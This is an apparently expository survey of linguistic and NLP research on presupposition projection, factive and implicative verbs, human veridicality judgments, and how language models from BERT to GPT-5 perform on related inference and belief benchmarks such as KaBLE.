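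The 1973 rule correctly predicts that the presupposition that Theo has a wife survives, because hating sonnets doesn't entail having a wife. The newer approach does better with "If John is a scuba diver, he will bring his wetsuit", from which a reader may conclude only that John has a wetsuit if he dives. Under the 1973 rule, the presupposition that John has a wetsuit disappears only if we already assume that divers have wetsuits. Under the newer approach, a listener who had never thought about it can pick up that assumption from the sentence.

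A common defence of the conditional presupposition is that listeners strengthen it. Hating sonnets has no sensible connection to having a wife, so a speaker who takes it for granted that Theo has a wife if he hates sonnets most likely knows that he has a wife anyway. Diving and wetsuits are connected, so that conditional makes sense as it stands. In terms of probability, listeners tend to keep the condition if A makes the presupposition much more likely, and drop it if A makes little difference.

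In *On Presupposition Projection with Trivalent Connectives*, Winter argues that the extra step is unnecessary because a logic with three truth values can avoid the proviso problem, using a generalised version of the 1973 filtering rules. Linguists have not settled the matter, which makes it harder to use such sentences to grade language models.

### Do models infer that Theo has a wife?

IMPPRES, which Paloma Jeretic and colleagues published in 2020, was an early dataset that put presuppositions into natural language inference format. Its conditionals were simple, and it did not address the proviso problem.

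Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, built a test specifically for that problem. They began with 900 conditionals from an earlier dataset of their own. In each, the second clause contains a possessive, such as "his wife", or the word "again", and the hypothesis states the presupposition without any condition. The human label for all 900 pairs is entailment. The researchers also gave every pair a theory label of neutral, because a conditional such as "If Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife" does not entail that he has one. Modified versions of the sentences brought the total to about 8,500.

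They tested four small models: the BERT-like classifiers RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with about a billion parameters each. With no extra training on conditionals, RoBERTa and DeBERTa matched the human label on all 900 original pairs and the theory label on none. Llama matched the human label on 74% to 86% of pairs, depending on sentence type, and Gemma matched it less often.

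These scores are weak evidence for the human labels over the theory labels. A program that always answers "entailment" would also score 100% on the original pairs, and the 0% follows from the 100%, because an answer that matches the human label can't match the theory label. The original pairs also can't contain a filtered presupposition, so the 900 pairs would not reveal a model that makes the serious projection error of inferring "Theo has a wife" from "If Theo has a wife, she hates sonnets".

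The wording of the prompt is also a problem, because it required Llama and Gemma to judge whether the hypothesis "must always be true". By that standard, "neutral" is a defensible answer for Theo, since a speaker can take back a projected presupposition. Some of the models' supposed errors may come from following the instructions literally.

The modified sentences are more informative. "If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch Star Wars again" implies that Nadia has watched Star Wars. If we change the film to Titanic in the premise but not the hypothesis, the correct label becomes neutral. Without extra training, the models gave that label to only 24% to 52% of these modified sentences. After fine-tuning on the earlier dataset, all four models scored below 4% on the ones with "again". They did somewhat better on possessives, and Llama got more than 80% of one type right.

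Some of these items are less clear than the Titanic one. Somebody who will never watch "a George Lucas movie" again may well have seen Star Wars. But this lack of clarity can't explain scores near zero. The models seem to have learned to associate "again" with the answer "entailment", largely regardless of what the person would be doing again.

Fine-tuning caused a different error when the researchers changed the if-clause. Accuracy on modified "again" sentences fell to 47% for Llama and below 15% for the others, although all except Gemma had scored above 80% before fine-tuning. The likely cause is that the training data contained sentences in which "again" followed a related if-clause and the correct label was neutral. The models apparently learned to label that combination neutral, and did so even where the label was wrong.

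It is also unclear how far results for "his wife" and "again" carry over to verbs. Karttunen had concluded by 2007 that no single theory could cover everything that linguists call presupposition. He thought that possessives and "again" probably work much like pronouns, which refer to something earlier in the text, and that factive and implicative verbs do not.

### People and larger models

Azin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals*, compared models with people directly. They wrote 90 conditionals, three for each of 30 possessions and relatives, such as a wetsuit, a smartphone or a sister. The three had a relevant if-clause ("If Jack is a scuba diver"), a somewhat relevant one (he likes swimming) and an irrelevant one (he likes coffee). The researchers asked 120 English speakers to assume that whoever said the sentence was honest and reliable, and to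 rate from 0 to 7 how likely it was that, for example, Jack had a wetsuit. Four models did the same task.

People gave their highest ratings, about 5.3 on average, when the if-clause was relevant and the possession was a common one. Their ratings were substantially lower when the if-clause was irrelevant. The models' averages, when they saw the sentence with no background information, were as follows:

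| Model | Relevant | Somewhat relevant | Irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 5.83 | 5.93 | 6.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.60 | 6.53 | 6.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.60 | 4.83 | 5.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.37 | 6.20 | 6.03 |

GPT-5 and Gemini, the larger models, were most confident where people were least confident. GPT-5's ratings did not correlate significantly with the human ratings, whether or not the prompt included a line of background, such as where the person came from. Qwen's ratings correlated most strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.25 without background and 0.38 with it.

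Azin and colleagues treat the human ratings as the standard. GPT-5 gave a 6 both to "If Jack is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit" and to "If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit", and they infer that it relied on the possessive and ignored whether the if-clause was relevant. But a reliable speaker who says "her wetsuit" takes for granted that Sara has one. The strengthening account also predicts that readers will drop the condition precisely when the if-clause is irrelevant, which should make them more confident that she has a wetsuit. GPT-5 and Gemini behaved as the account predicts, but the human raters did not.

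"If Sara likes coffee, she'll bring her wetsuit" is such an odd sentence that the human participants may well have ignored it and considered only how many people own wetsuits. Their ratings after irrelevant if-clauses closely followed how common the possession was, which fits this guess. So GPT-5's disagreement with people is not good evidence that it misses presuppositions.

The researchers also had another language model grade the explanations against a checklist drawn from linguistic theory. When the prompt included background information, GPT-5's explanations met 63% of the criteria and Qwen's met 39%, although Qwen had agreed with people more than GPT-5 had. Two linguistics students checked a sample and agreed with 79% of the grader's decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect how well the models explain themselves.

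### Missing a presupposition and losing it

A model that gets "Taro might have come too" wrong may have failed to detect that "too" presupposes that somebody else came, in which case it will also get "Taro came too" wrong. Or it may have detected the presupposition but failed to project it, wrongly treating "might" as cancelling it. In that case it will get "Taro came too" right.

Mikami and Yanaka (2026) found evidence of both in *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference*. Focus particles are small words that attach to part of a sentence and mean things like "also", "only" or "even". For example, *Taro-mo kita* ("Taro also came") presupposes that someone other than Taro came. The researchers built a dataset of 5,737 inference problems with these particles. Three native speakers without training in linguistics labelled a sample, and the researchers discarded the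 types of problem on which the majority disagreed with the intended answer.

Of these problems, 1,057 depend on a presupposition, and most of the models did far worse on them:

| Model | All problems | Presupposition problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 42% |
| LLM-jp-4 8B Instruct | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 38% |
| Swallow 3.1 70B | 70% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 54% |

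The figures for all problems include the presupposition problems, so the real gap between those and the other problems is wider. GPT-5.2's score on the other 4,680 problems works out at about 95%. The small Llama model is an exception only because it answered "yes" to most problems, whatever they were about.

Disputed labels explain at most part of this. Linguists disagree about whether *sae* ("even") presupposes that someone else did the same thing, and GPT-5.2 got only 28% of the presupposition problems with *sae* right. The presupposition of *mo* is much less disputed, but GPT-5.2 still got only 47% of the problems with *mo* right.

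To find out what was going wrong, Mikami and Yanaka read the reasoning that one model, LLM-jp-4 8B Thinking, wrote out before answering. The model often failed to detect the presupposition. Given "Even Taro submitted a report", it wrote that the sentence did not specify whether others had submitted one. That sentence contains no "might" or "not", so projection can't be the problem. Occasionally the model failed to project the presupposition. According to the researchers, "Perhaps only Ichiro came as a customer" presupposes that Ichiro came, but the model treated this as uncertain because of the "perhaps".

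This is one small model, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. The overall scores do not show how GPT-5.2's errors divide between the two types, but a small follow-up suggests that detection was at least part of its problem. The researchers turned 45 of the problems with *mo* into ordinary questions, such as whether anyone other than Taro submitted a report, given that Taro also submitted one. GPT-5.2 got 4 of the 45 right, while Llama 3.1 70B got 38. A strict idea of what counts as entailment cannot easily explain GPT-5.2's low score, because the questions didn't mention entailment.

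Models did better after seeing one solved problem of the same type with different words. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90% on the whole dataset, and Swallow 3.1 70B from 70% to 98%. The models may have learned the inference from the example, but they could also have improved by copying its answer, because the example always had the same correct label as the problem that followed.

### Questions that take something false for granted

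In the tests so far, a model should usually accept a presupposition it detects, but in a real conversation it should sometimes reject one because it is false. In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked models questions in German about things that German politicians had never done. One question was whether the AfD, a right-wing party, resented the fact that its co-chair Tino Chrupalla had held a language course at the conference of the centre-right CDU. Llama answered that the AfD did resent it and that some members had criticised it as cooperation with a party they reject.

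That answer would count as evidence of success on a test of inference, because Llama treated the complement of "resent the fact that" as true, as a factive expression requires. Its mistake was to accept the question's false presupposition. To answer well, a model has to identify the presupposition, detect that it is false, and reject it instead of answering yes or no.

The researchers wrote 1,104 questions with 23 different triggers, put each to the models three times and sorted the answers by hand:

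| Model | Rejected the false claim | Went along with it | Unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 50% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 92% | 6% |

These models are old, and newer ones may do much better, but GPT-4o's errors still suggest which step went wrong. Adding a negation or "possibly" to the question made no significant difference, so projection was probably not the difficulty. Plausibility made a large difference. GPT-4o rejected 94% of the claims about unlikely activities, such as karaoke, but only 74% of the claims about ordinary ones, such as giving a speech. It also rejected fewer claims when the two parties were the centre-left SPD and the left-wing Die Linke (70%) than when they were the AfD and Die Linke (91%). It is much easier to rule out that a politician sang karaoke at a rival's conference than that anyone from a neighbouring party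 ever gave a speech there.

Sieker and colleagues chose claims that they expected people to reject outright, but they did not test people. People also tend to examine presupposed claims less critically than asserted ones. A tester could narrow down the cause of a model's failure by asking about the claim directly, for example whether Chrupalla held a language course at the CDU conference. If the model answers no but still accepts the question about resentment that presupposes it, the failure came from not detecting the presupposition or not challenging it, rather than from missing knowledge.

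## How human readers judge embedded claims, and how BERT compared

Signatures and projection rules describe what a sentence commits its speaker to. Readers often conclude more than that, so test builders have to decide whether a model's answers should match the rules or readers' judgments.

### Sentence meaning and speaker meaning

In 2005 Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch argued that inference tests should test only sentence meaning, which is what follows from a sentence's words and grammar regardless of context. Manning (2006), in *Robust Textual Inference*, instead described the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", using whatever common sense is needed. Supporters of this view want tests to measure speaker meaning, which is what a reader would take the speaker to be conveying.

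The best argument for labeling by sentence meaning is that it keeps knowledge of the language apart from knowledge of the world. De Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) point out in *Did It Happen?* that a reader of "X alleges that S" may fairly conclude that S is true if X is a trustworthy source, and may suspect that S is false if X is known for spreading disinformation. The verb means the same thing in both cases. A test that uses readers' conclusions as its labels measures a model's knowledge of English together with its assessment of X, and the labels go out of date when X's reputation changes. A program that gets the sentence meaning right can still add a judgment about the source afterwards.

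The best argument for speaker meaning is that people read to find out what happened. If the New York Times reports that "United Widget said that its chairman resigned", readers conclude that the chairman resigned. A program that answers "unknown" because people can say false things misses information that readers get from the sentence.

De Marneffe and colleagues measured how often this happens. They started from FactBank, a collection of news reports in which trained annotators had marked each event as certain, probable, possible or unknown, with instructions to ignore the reliability of the source and anything they knew about the world. They then showed 642 of the sentences to ordinary readers, ten per sentence, and asked whether the event did or would happen. At least six of the ten readers agreed on 500 sentences. When the FactBank label was something other than "unknown", the majority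 of readers agreed with it on 323 of 344 sentences, or 94%. But of the 156 events labeled unknown in FactBank, readers judged only 21 to be unknown. They called 94 certainly true and 12 certainly false, and put the rest somewhere in between.

Most of this gap comes from verbs like "say". All ten readers accepted that the chief financial officer of Magna International had resigned, although the sentence only reports that the company said so. But readers still took the wording around the event into account. When officials said they were "highly confident" that an offer would be approved, all ten chose "probable".

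These results are compatible with the sentence-meaning view, because the two groups answered different questions. You can believe that the officer resigned and still accept that companies sometimes say false things, and de Marneffe and colleagues agree that "say" does not by itself guarantee that its complement is true. The choice between speaker meaning and sentence meaning depends on the purpose of the test. Speaker meaning makes sense for a program that extracts facts from newspapers. A test of whether a model can combine the meanings of a sentence's parts needs labels that follow from those parts, which sentence meaning provides.

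Judging sentences by speaker meaning also doesn't always produce a single label. On 162 of the 642 sentences, two categories each got at least three of the ten votes. When the White House said it would do "whatever is necessary" to ensure compliance with sanctions, five readers thought compliance was probable and five thought the sentence left it open. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, found that such disagreements often persist when researchers collect more ratings or change how much context the raters see.

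### The veridicality bias

In *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) treated inference as a matter of speaker meaning and collected human judgments for a wide range of verbs. They took sentences from MultiNLI, a large inference dataset, in which a verb comes before "to" or "that". From a sentence like "He knows that the answer is 5", they extracted the complement, "The answer is 5", and used it as the hypothesis. They paired it once with the original sentence and once with a negated version, "He does not know that the answer is 5".

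Three crowd workers rated each pair from −2 (the hypothesis is definitely not true) to 2 (it is definitely true). In the instructions, the researchers deliberately gave no examples of how far common sense should count. After dropping pairs that any rater found nonsensical, they had 1,498 sentences, each in a plain and a negated form. The sentences covered 137 verbs, counting "hope to" and "hope that" separately.

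On average, most verbs behaved roughly as their signatures predict. The main exception was that raters drew conclusions where the signature has a 0. Verbs marked 0/0, such as "think that" and "want to", tended to behave like "manage to", with raters leaning towards true in the plain sentence and towards false in the negated one. Ross and Pavlick call this a veridicality bias. Here are some of their sentences with the average ratings:

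| Sentence | Signature | Plain | Negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| David Plotz failed to change my mind. | −/+ | −2.0 | 1.67 |
| The GAO has indicated that it is unwilling to compromise. | 0/0 | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| But most visitors prefer to linger in Formentera. | 0/0 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| Everyone knows that the CPI is the most accurate. | +/+ | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| I know that I was born to succeed. | +/+ | 0.7 | 0.3 |

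The ratings for the two 0/0 sentences look like sensible guesses. An agency such as the GAO is a good authority on whether it is willing to compromise, and holidaymakers who prefer to linger generally do. Neither sentence entails its conclusion, but the raters weren't asked to judge entailment.

Part of the bias comes from how Ross and Pavlick assigned the signatures. They used an existing dictionary and gave 0/0 to every verb it didn't list, so 93 of the 137 verbs are in that class. One of them is "happen to", which they use elsewhere in the paper as an example of a +/− verb. Another is "prove that", although what someone has proved is true. "See that" is in the factive class, but "saw that" has a separate entry as 0/0. If a rater concludes from "she happened to look up" that she looked up, the rater is following the meaning of the verb, but Ross and Pavlick count that as bias.

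However, the bias also appears in a dataset with different sentences. Aaron Steven White and Kyle Rawlins created MegaVeridicality in 2018 to measure the effect of the verb alone, using sentences with almost no other content, such as "Someone added that a particular thing happened". Participants were asked whether that thing happened and answered "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no". Jiang and de Marneffe, in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, scored these answers as 3, 0 and −3 and compared the averages with the signatures. The signatures predict 0 for both the sentence with "added" and "A particular person didn't refuse to do a particular thing", but each averaged 2.1, which is the score if seven in ten people answer "yes" and the others "maybe".

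Nobody can have background knowledge about a particular person doing a particular thing, so some of the bias must come from the verbs or from general expectations about why people say such things, as with invited inferences.

### How much depends on the verb

The ratings also varied among sentences with the same verb. In the table, the plain forms of the two sentences with "know" are one point apart. Grammar may explain some of the difference under negation, since "I don't know that" often loses its presupposition. But "I know that I was born to succeed" should entail that the speaker was born to succeed, and it got only 0.7, probably because the raters doubted the speaker.

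Ross and Pavlick measured how well signatures predict the ratings with a statistic called R², the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for. If the predictor sorts the sentences into groups, then

R² = 1 − (squared error when we predict each rating from its group's average) / (squared error when we predict each rating from the overall average).

When they grouped the sentences by signature, R² was about 0.11. They concluded that veridicality judgments depend heavily on context, and suggested that better models of context might eventually make signatures unnecessary.

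But in a footnote they report that R² was about 0.72 when they grouped the sentences by verb. If context mostly determined the judgments, knowing the verb wouldn't help nearly that much. The verb seems to matter a great deal, and most of the information seems to be lost when verbs are grouped into the eight classes. This is partly because of the misfiled verbs, and partly because even a correct 0/0 class contains both "decide to" and "wish to", although people usually do what they have decided to do and often don't get what they wish for.

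With 137 groups and 1,498 sentences, even random groups would account for about 9% of the variation, and adjusting for this lowers the figure of 0.72 to about 0.69. The averages contain noise, because only three people rated each pair. One rater's scores correlated with the average of the other two at 0.78 for plain sentences and 0.74 for negated ones, which suggests roughly an eighth of the variation is noise. After both adjustments, a little under a fifth of the variation is left for everything else in the sentence. Ross and Pavlick tried adding features such as tense and whether the subject was "I", but these made no noteworthy difference.

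Their conclusion still has some merit, because the raters saw short, isolated sentences without most of the context that readers normally have. A little more text can reverse a judgment. Sentences with "was convinced that" mostly got ratings between neutral and true, but one of them continued "but it appears I was mistaken", and raters took its complement to be false. So the data support a narrower claim than Ross and Pavlick's. For isolated sentences, a signature is a poor summary of a verb, but the verb itself predicts well what readers will conclude.

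### What BERT had learned

Ross and Pavlick then tested BERT, which Google released in 2018. They fine-tuned it on MultiNLI, leaving out the examples they had used to build their test. BERT gave each pair a probability for entailment, neutral and contradiction. To compare its answers with the human ratings, they divided the rating scale, which ran from −2 to 2, into three equal parts, one for each label. An answer therefore counted as correct if it matched the human ratings, even if the signature predicted something else.

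| Signature | Examples | Sentences | Correct, plain | Correct, negated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +/+ | realize that, know that | 212 | 62% | 29% |
| +/− | manage to, begin to | 100 | 57% | 73% |
| −/+ | forget to, fail to | 25 | 80% | 52% |
| 0/+ | suspect that, explain that | 63 | 27% | 43% |
| 0/− | attempt to | 28 | 11% | 71% |
| −/0 | refuse to, decline to | 55 | 93% | 2% |
| +/0 | show that, confirm that | 80 | 38% | 54% |
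| 0/0 | try to, hope to | 935 | 21% | 44% |
| All | | 1,498 | 34% | 44% |

With three labels, random guessing would also score about 34%. Yet BERT's scores correlated fairly well with the human ratings, at 0.63 for plain sentences and 0.57 for negated ones. BERT ranked the sentences roughly as people did, but its answers were too extreme. For plain sentences, it nearly always put more than 99% of the probability on one label.

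This explains the poor result for plain 0/0 sentences. Where people leaned towards taking the complement as true, BERT tended to predict entailment with near certainty. If it did so for almost all of these sentences, its 21% accuracy implies that the average human rating reached the entailment range for only about a fifth of them, which would mean that the human bias was usually mild.

The 2% for negated "refuse" sentences, about one correct answer in 55, is harder to interpret. Readers usually take "The commission did not refuse to interpret it" to mean that the commission interpreted it, and BERT's answers rarely matched theirs. But a model that applied the signature perfectly would answer "neutral" and score about as low, so the result doesn't show that BERT failed to learn the verb's signature.

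To find out what BERT was relying on, Ross and Pavlick moved verbs into sentences where they had not originally appeared. They then compared BERT's new predictions with its predictions for the verb's own sentences and with its predictions for the dataset as a whole. They used a measure called KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Verbs like "fail to" and "forget to" give the clearest results:

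- **New main verb.** The researchers changed, for example, "He attempted to overcome the sensation" to "He tried to overcome the sensation". When they inserted verbs of the "fail to" type into plain sentences, BERT's predictions were 0.04 from those for the verbs' own sentences and 1.32 from those for the whole dataset. So the predictions followed the verb.
- **New verb inside the complement.** Here the same sentence became "He attempted to try the sensation". A model that only reacts to the presence of a word would treat this like the change of main verb. But for the "fail to" type, the predictions stayed 0.04 from those for the whole dataset and 1.36 from those for the verbs' own sentences.
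- **Wrong type of complement.** The researchers put verbs that take "to" into sentences with "that", which produced oddities like "I tried that the department had acted illegally". The divergence from the predictions for the verbs' own sentences was 1.72, compared with 0.05 when the type of complement matched.

BERT was therefore sensitive to the verb, its position and the type of complement, all of which it would need to tell "forget to" from "forget that". It handled position less well in negated sentences. When the researchers put verbs of the "manage to" type inside a negated sentence's complement, BERT's predictions should hardly have changed, but they moved to within 0.01 of those for "manage to" as the main verb. Many of the altered sentences are nonsense with no correct answer, so the experiments show what influenced BERT but not whether it understood the sentences.

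Jiang and de Marneffe later trained BERT directly on human ratings, including those Ross and Pavlick had collected. The model learned what raters usually conclude from each verb but made little use of the rest of the sentence. Among sentences with the same verb, type of complement and polarity, the average variance was 0.64 for the human ratings and 0.19 for BERT's predictions. On a scale from −3 to 3, the human rating was −2 for the "was convinced" sentence that ends with the speaker admitting the mistake, but BERT predicted 0.98, close to its usual prediction for "convince".

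They also found that BERT's score depended on the choice between sentence meaning and speaker meaning. Of BERT's disagreements with the FactBank labels, 44% were reported events, such as those under "said", that FactBank labels neutral and BERT predicted to be factual. Ordinary readers would judge many of those predictions correct.

These results all come from one 2018 model, BERT, fine-tuned in particular ways. Today's language models are much larger and trained on far more text, so their scores can't be inferred from BERT's.

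### Whether factive verbs form a class

If readers' judgments vary this much, the classes themselves may be in doubt. The CommitmentBank, which de Marneffe, Mandy Simons and Judith Tonhauser published in 2019, contains sentences from newspapers, fiction and conversation in which a verb with a "that" clause stands under negation, a question, a modal or "if". It covers 45 verbs and similar expressions. The factive verbs were among those whose "that" clauses readers were most likely to accept, but there was no clear gap between them and the rest.

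In *Are there factive predicates?*, Degen and Tonhauser looked for such a gap in six experiments with 20 verbs and phrases. Five were standard factives: "know", "discover", "reveal", "see" and "be annoyed". Linguists consider another nine, such as "admit", "hear" and "inform", factive only in some uses. The other six, including "think", "pretend" and "be right", were nonfactive.

Two of the experiments measured projection. Participants read, for example, that Helen asks "Did Amanda discover that Danny ate the last cupcake?" and then judged whether Helen was certain that Danny ate it. The other four measured entailment. In two of them, participants read that Edward proved that Grace visited her sister and judged whether it follows that Grace visited her. In the other two, they judged whether a remark like "Edward heard that Mary is pregnant, but she isn't" is contradictory. Each task had one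 version with a sliding scale and one with a yes-or-no choice.

In the projection experiments, the averages rose gradually from "pretend" to "be annoyed", with no break where the factives should begin. On the sliding scale, "inform" scored higher than "discover", and "acknowledge" higher than "reveal", although only "discover" and "reveal" are standard factives. In the entailment experiments, no verb or phrase consistently matched the control sentences, whose conclusions clearly follow. Degen and Tonhauser conclude that there is little support for a sharp division between factive and nonfactive verbs.

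They also point out that some linguists call a verb "factive" if it presupposes its complement, while others require it to entail the complement as well. "Make clear" normally presupposes its complement, but you can say without contradiction that Joan made clear that the groom is unreliable, though she was wrong because he is very reliable. People sometimes even use "know" for beliefs that turned out to be false, as when they write that everyone knew stress caused ulcers until two Australian doctors proved that bacteria cause them. As with "regret", such sentences may only report the believer's point of view, but a participant in an experiment might reasonably take them as evidence that "know" doesn't entail its complement.

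In *Factivity, presupposition projection, and the role of discrete knowledge in gradient inference*, Grove and White reply that average ratings can be gradual even when the underlying meanings are not. Suppose 100 people hear "My uncle is running the race" and rate from 1 to 10 how likely he is to have good managerial skills. Half of them think he is competing and answer about 2, and the other half think he is organising the race and answer about 8. The average is 5, even though "run" has two separate meanings and nobody answered near 5.

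The same could happen with factive verbs. Suppose, to simplify, that on 60% of occasions a listener takes the speaker's question with "discover" to presuppose its complement, and on the other 40% falls back on a background belief that the complement is 50% likely. There are two ways to get the same average:

- If the presupposition is either present or absent on each occasion, 60% of the ratings will be near 1 and 40% near 0.5. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.
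- If the presupposition itself is a matter of degree, everyone might give a rating near 0.8.

Distinguishing these possibilities requires looking at the spread of the ratings, not just the averages. Grove and White built statistical models of both possibilities and compared how well they fitted the ratings from an earlier study by Degen and Tonhauser. They then did the same with a replication and two new datasets that changed the method. The models with an all-or-nothing presupposition fitted all four datasets better.

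This is good evidence against treating the averages as degrees of factivity, but it doesn't justify returning to the old classes. A verb that carries its presupposition on only some occasions has no single signature. Grove and White leave open what determines whether the presupposition is present. It could be an ambiguity in the verb or the question that listeners think the conversation is about. They also report a 2022 analysis by Kane, Gantt and White, which grouped verbs by the inferences people drew and the grammatical patterns the verbs occur in. It found factive classes, but these consisted mainly of emotional verbs such as "love" and "hate", while "know" and "realize" belonged to classes with weaker inferences.

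Raters also disagreed in Ross and Pavlick's data, and averaging their ratings can hide this. For the sentence "White ethnics have ceased to be the dominant force in urban life", the three raters chose −2, 1 and 2. The average is close to neutral, which none of them chose. Jiang and de Marneffe removed 250 pairs from the dataset because each had received both positive and negative ratings.

### Whether language models reproduce the human pattern

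In *Are explicit belief representations necessary?*, Pan and Bergen gave GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o the same kind of task that Degen and Tonhauser had given to people. They used the same 20 verbs and phrases, and varied how plausible the embedded claim was. For example, a model might be told that Julian is German and that Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" It then rated from 0 to 1 whether Paul was certain that Julian dances salsa. In another version Julian was Cuban, and both people and models rate a Cuban Julian as more likely to dance salsa.

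Like people, all three models gave higher ratings when the complement was more plausible. The average difference was 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.08 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also reproduced the gradual differences between verbs, but the other two did so only when the complement was plausible. When it was implausible, they gave low ratings to nearly every verb, with exceptions such as "know" and "be annoyed". The background fact seems to have outweighed the verb in their ratings.

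GPT-4's ratings for "know" did not differ significantly from people's, while GPT-4o's were 0.12 lower and GPT-3.5-turbo's were 0.28 lower. For "think", all three models' ratings were lower than people's, by 0.16 to 0.25.

Pan and Bergen also tested a Bayesian model, which calculates explicitly what Paul is likely to believe. It considers five questions that Paul could have asked: whether Julian dances salsa, and whether John knows or thinks that Julian does or doesn't. It assumes that Paul chooses a question that conveys his own belief well without being too long. A listener can then work backwards from the question to the belief. The model combines this with the listener's prior expectation roughly as follows:

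listener's estimate ∝ a × (chance that Paul would choose this question, given the belief) + (1 − a) × (prior probability of the belief)

Here *a* is the probability that the question is about John's state of mind rather than about salsa, and it depends on the verb.

The Bayesian model fitted the human ratings for "know" and "think" better than any of the GPT models, and adding the GPT ratings did not significantly improve its fit. Pan and Bergen suggest that a system may need explicit representations of beliefs to draw these inferences as people do. But the Bayesian model had an advantage, because the researchers set its three adjustable values using people's ratings of the same two verbs, while the GPT models received only instructions. Even with this advantage, the Bayesian model's ratings for "think" were 0.22 too high, and GPT-4o's were too low by about the same amount.

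The results also depended on the wording of the question. When Pan and Bergen asked whether Paul "believes" the complement instead of whether he is "certain" of it, GPT-4 no longer reproduced the differences between verbs, although plausibility affected its ratings more as it affected people's. The three models are also old, so newer ones may behave differently.

Matching the average rating would be only a partial success. If Grove and White are right, an average of 0.8 for "discover" can come from some people who are sure that the complement is true and others who are guessing. A model that always answers 0.8 would match the average but neither group.

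## Known, believed and reported claims in large language models

Some of the experiments on human readers asked whether an event happened, and others asked whether a speaker was certain that it did. The answers can differ, so a tester who mixes up such questions can't tell what a model has misunderstood. If a sentence contains a claim X, a tester can ask three things about it:

- **Commitment:** does the sentence commit its speaker to X?
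- **Belief:** does the person it describes believe X?
- **Truth:** is X true?

Suppose X is "people use only 10% of their brains", which is a myth.

| Sentence | Is the speaker committed to X? | Does the person described believe X? | Is X true? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jo knows that X. | yes | yes | no |
| Jo believes that X. | no | yes | no |
| Jo doubts that X. | no | no | no |
| Someone told Jo that X. | no | unknown | no |
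| I believe that X. | yes, with a hedge | yes | no |

A verb's signature only helps with the commitment column. The truth column is the same in every row because the facts about brains don't depend on the verb. In the last row, the speaker and the person described are the same, so commitment and belief are hard to separate. "I believe that X" entails neither X nor its negation, but people often say it to assert X cautiously.

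Suppose a user writes, "I believe that people use only 10% of their brains. Do I believe that?" The answer is yes. A model that answers no because the claim is a myth has addressed whether the claim is true instead of whether the user believes it. The model may make this error even if it represents the meaning of "believe" correctly.

### False beliefs in the first person

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such cases, KaBLE ("Knowledge and Belief Evaluation"). It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from 1,000 statements, half true and half false. In some tasks the model must judge whether a statement is true, either by itself or after "I believe that". In others it must confirm that the user, or another person, such as Mary, holds the belief.

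The 2024 version covered 15 models. A journal version followed in November 2025 with 24, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, gives averages for newer models, meaning GPT-4o (May 2024) and later ones, and for older models:

| | Newer models | Older models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
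| Accuracy in judging false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| Drop when "I believe that" introduces a false claim | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop when "Mary believes that" introduces a false claim | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The newer models had almost no trouble with questions about Mary's false beliefs, so they can tell a false belief from a fact. But they tended to correct the user's own false beliefs when they should have acknowledged them. Correcting false beliefs is sensible in most conversations. In the test with German politicians, a model did badly if it went along with a false claim, whereas in KaBLE's belief questions it does badly if the false claim changes its answer.

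A model can acknowledge a belief and correct it in the same answer, for example by saying "Yes, you believe that, but it's a myth." In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, one of the researchers, describes an exchange in which ChatGPT did not acknowledge the belief. ChatGPT was told that the user believed the myth that we use only 10% of our brains, and was then asked what fraction the user believed we use. It explained that the idea is a myth and asked for more context. Zou adds that models designed for reasoning had similar problems.

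People confuse the questions too. Scimex introduced the press release by saying that the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief", but according to the release, they corrected the user and failed to acknowledge the belief.

Questions with "know" are harder to mark. If a user writes "I know that people use only 10% of their brains" and asks whether they do, the sentence commits the user to a false claim. A model could answer yes because the claim follows from the sentence, or no because the claim is false. The instructions have to make clear whether the tester is asking what follows from the sentence or what is true. Suzgun and colleagues also discuss non-factive uses of "know", like the one about stress and ulcers. In that sense a user can "know" a myth, so a model that agrees that the user knows it has not necessarily missed that knowledge normally requires truth.

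### Eighteen ways to state a belief

KaBLE states beliefs with the verb "believe". To test whether the results depend on this verb, Nguyen and Salim (2026) put 18 different expressions in front of KaBLE's 1,000 statements in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*. The model reads, for example, "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?" and chooses between yes, no and undeterminable. The official answer is always yes.

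They tested ten models with openly available weights, from Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. For each expression they computed a gap, which is the accuracy on true claims minus the accuracy on false ones. Averaged over the models, some of the gaps were:

| Expression | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| I vaguely remember that | +50 |
| I am certain that | +49 |
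| I believe that | +28 |
| I seriously doubt that | −14 |

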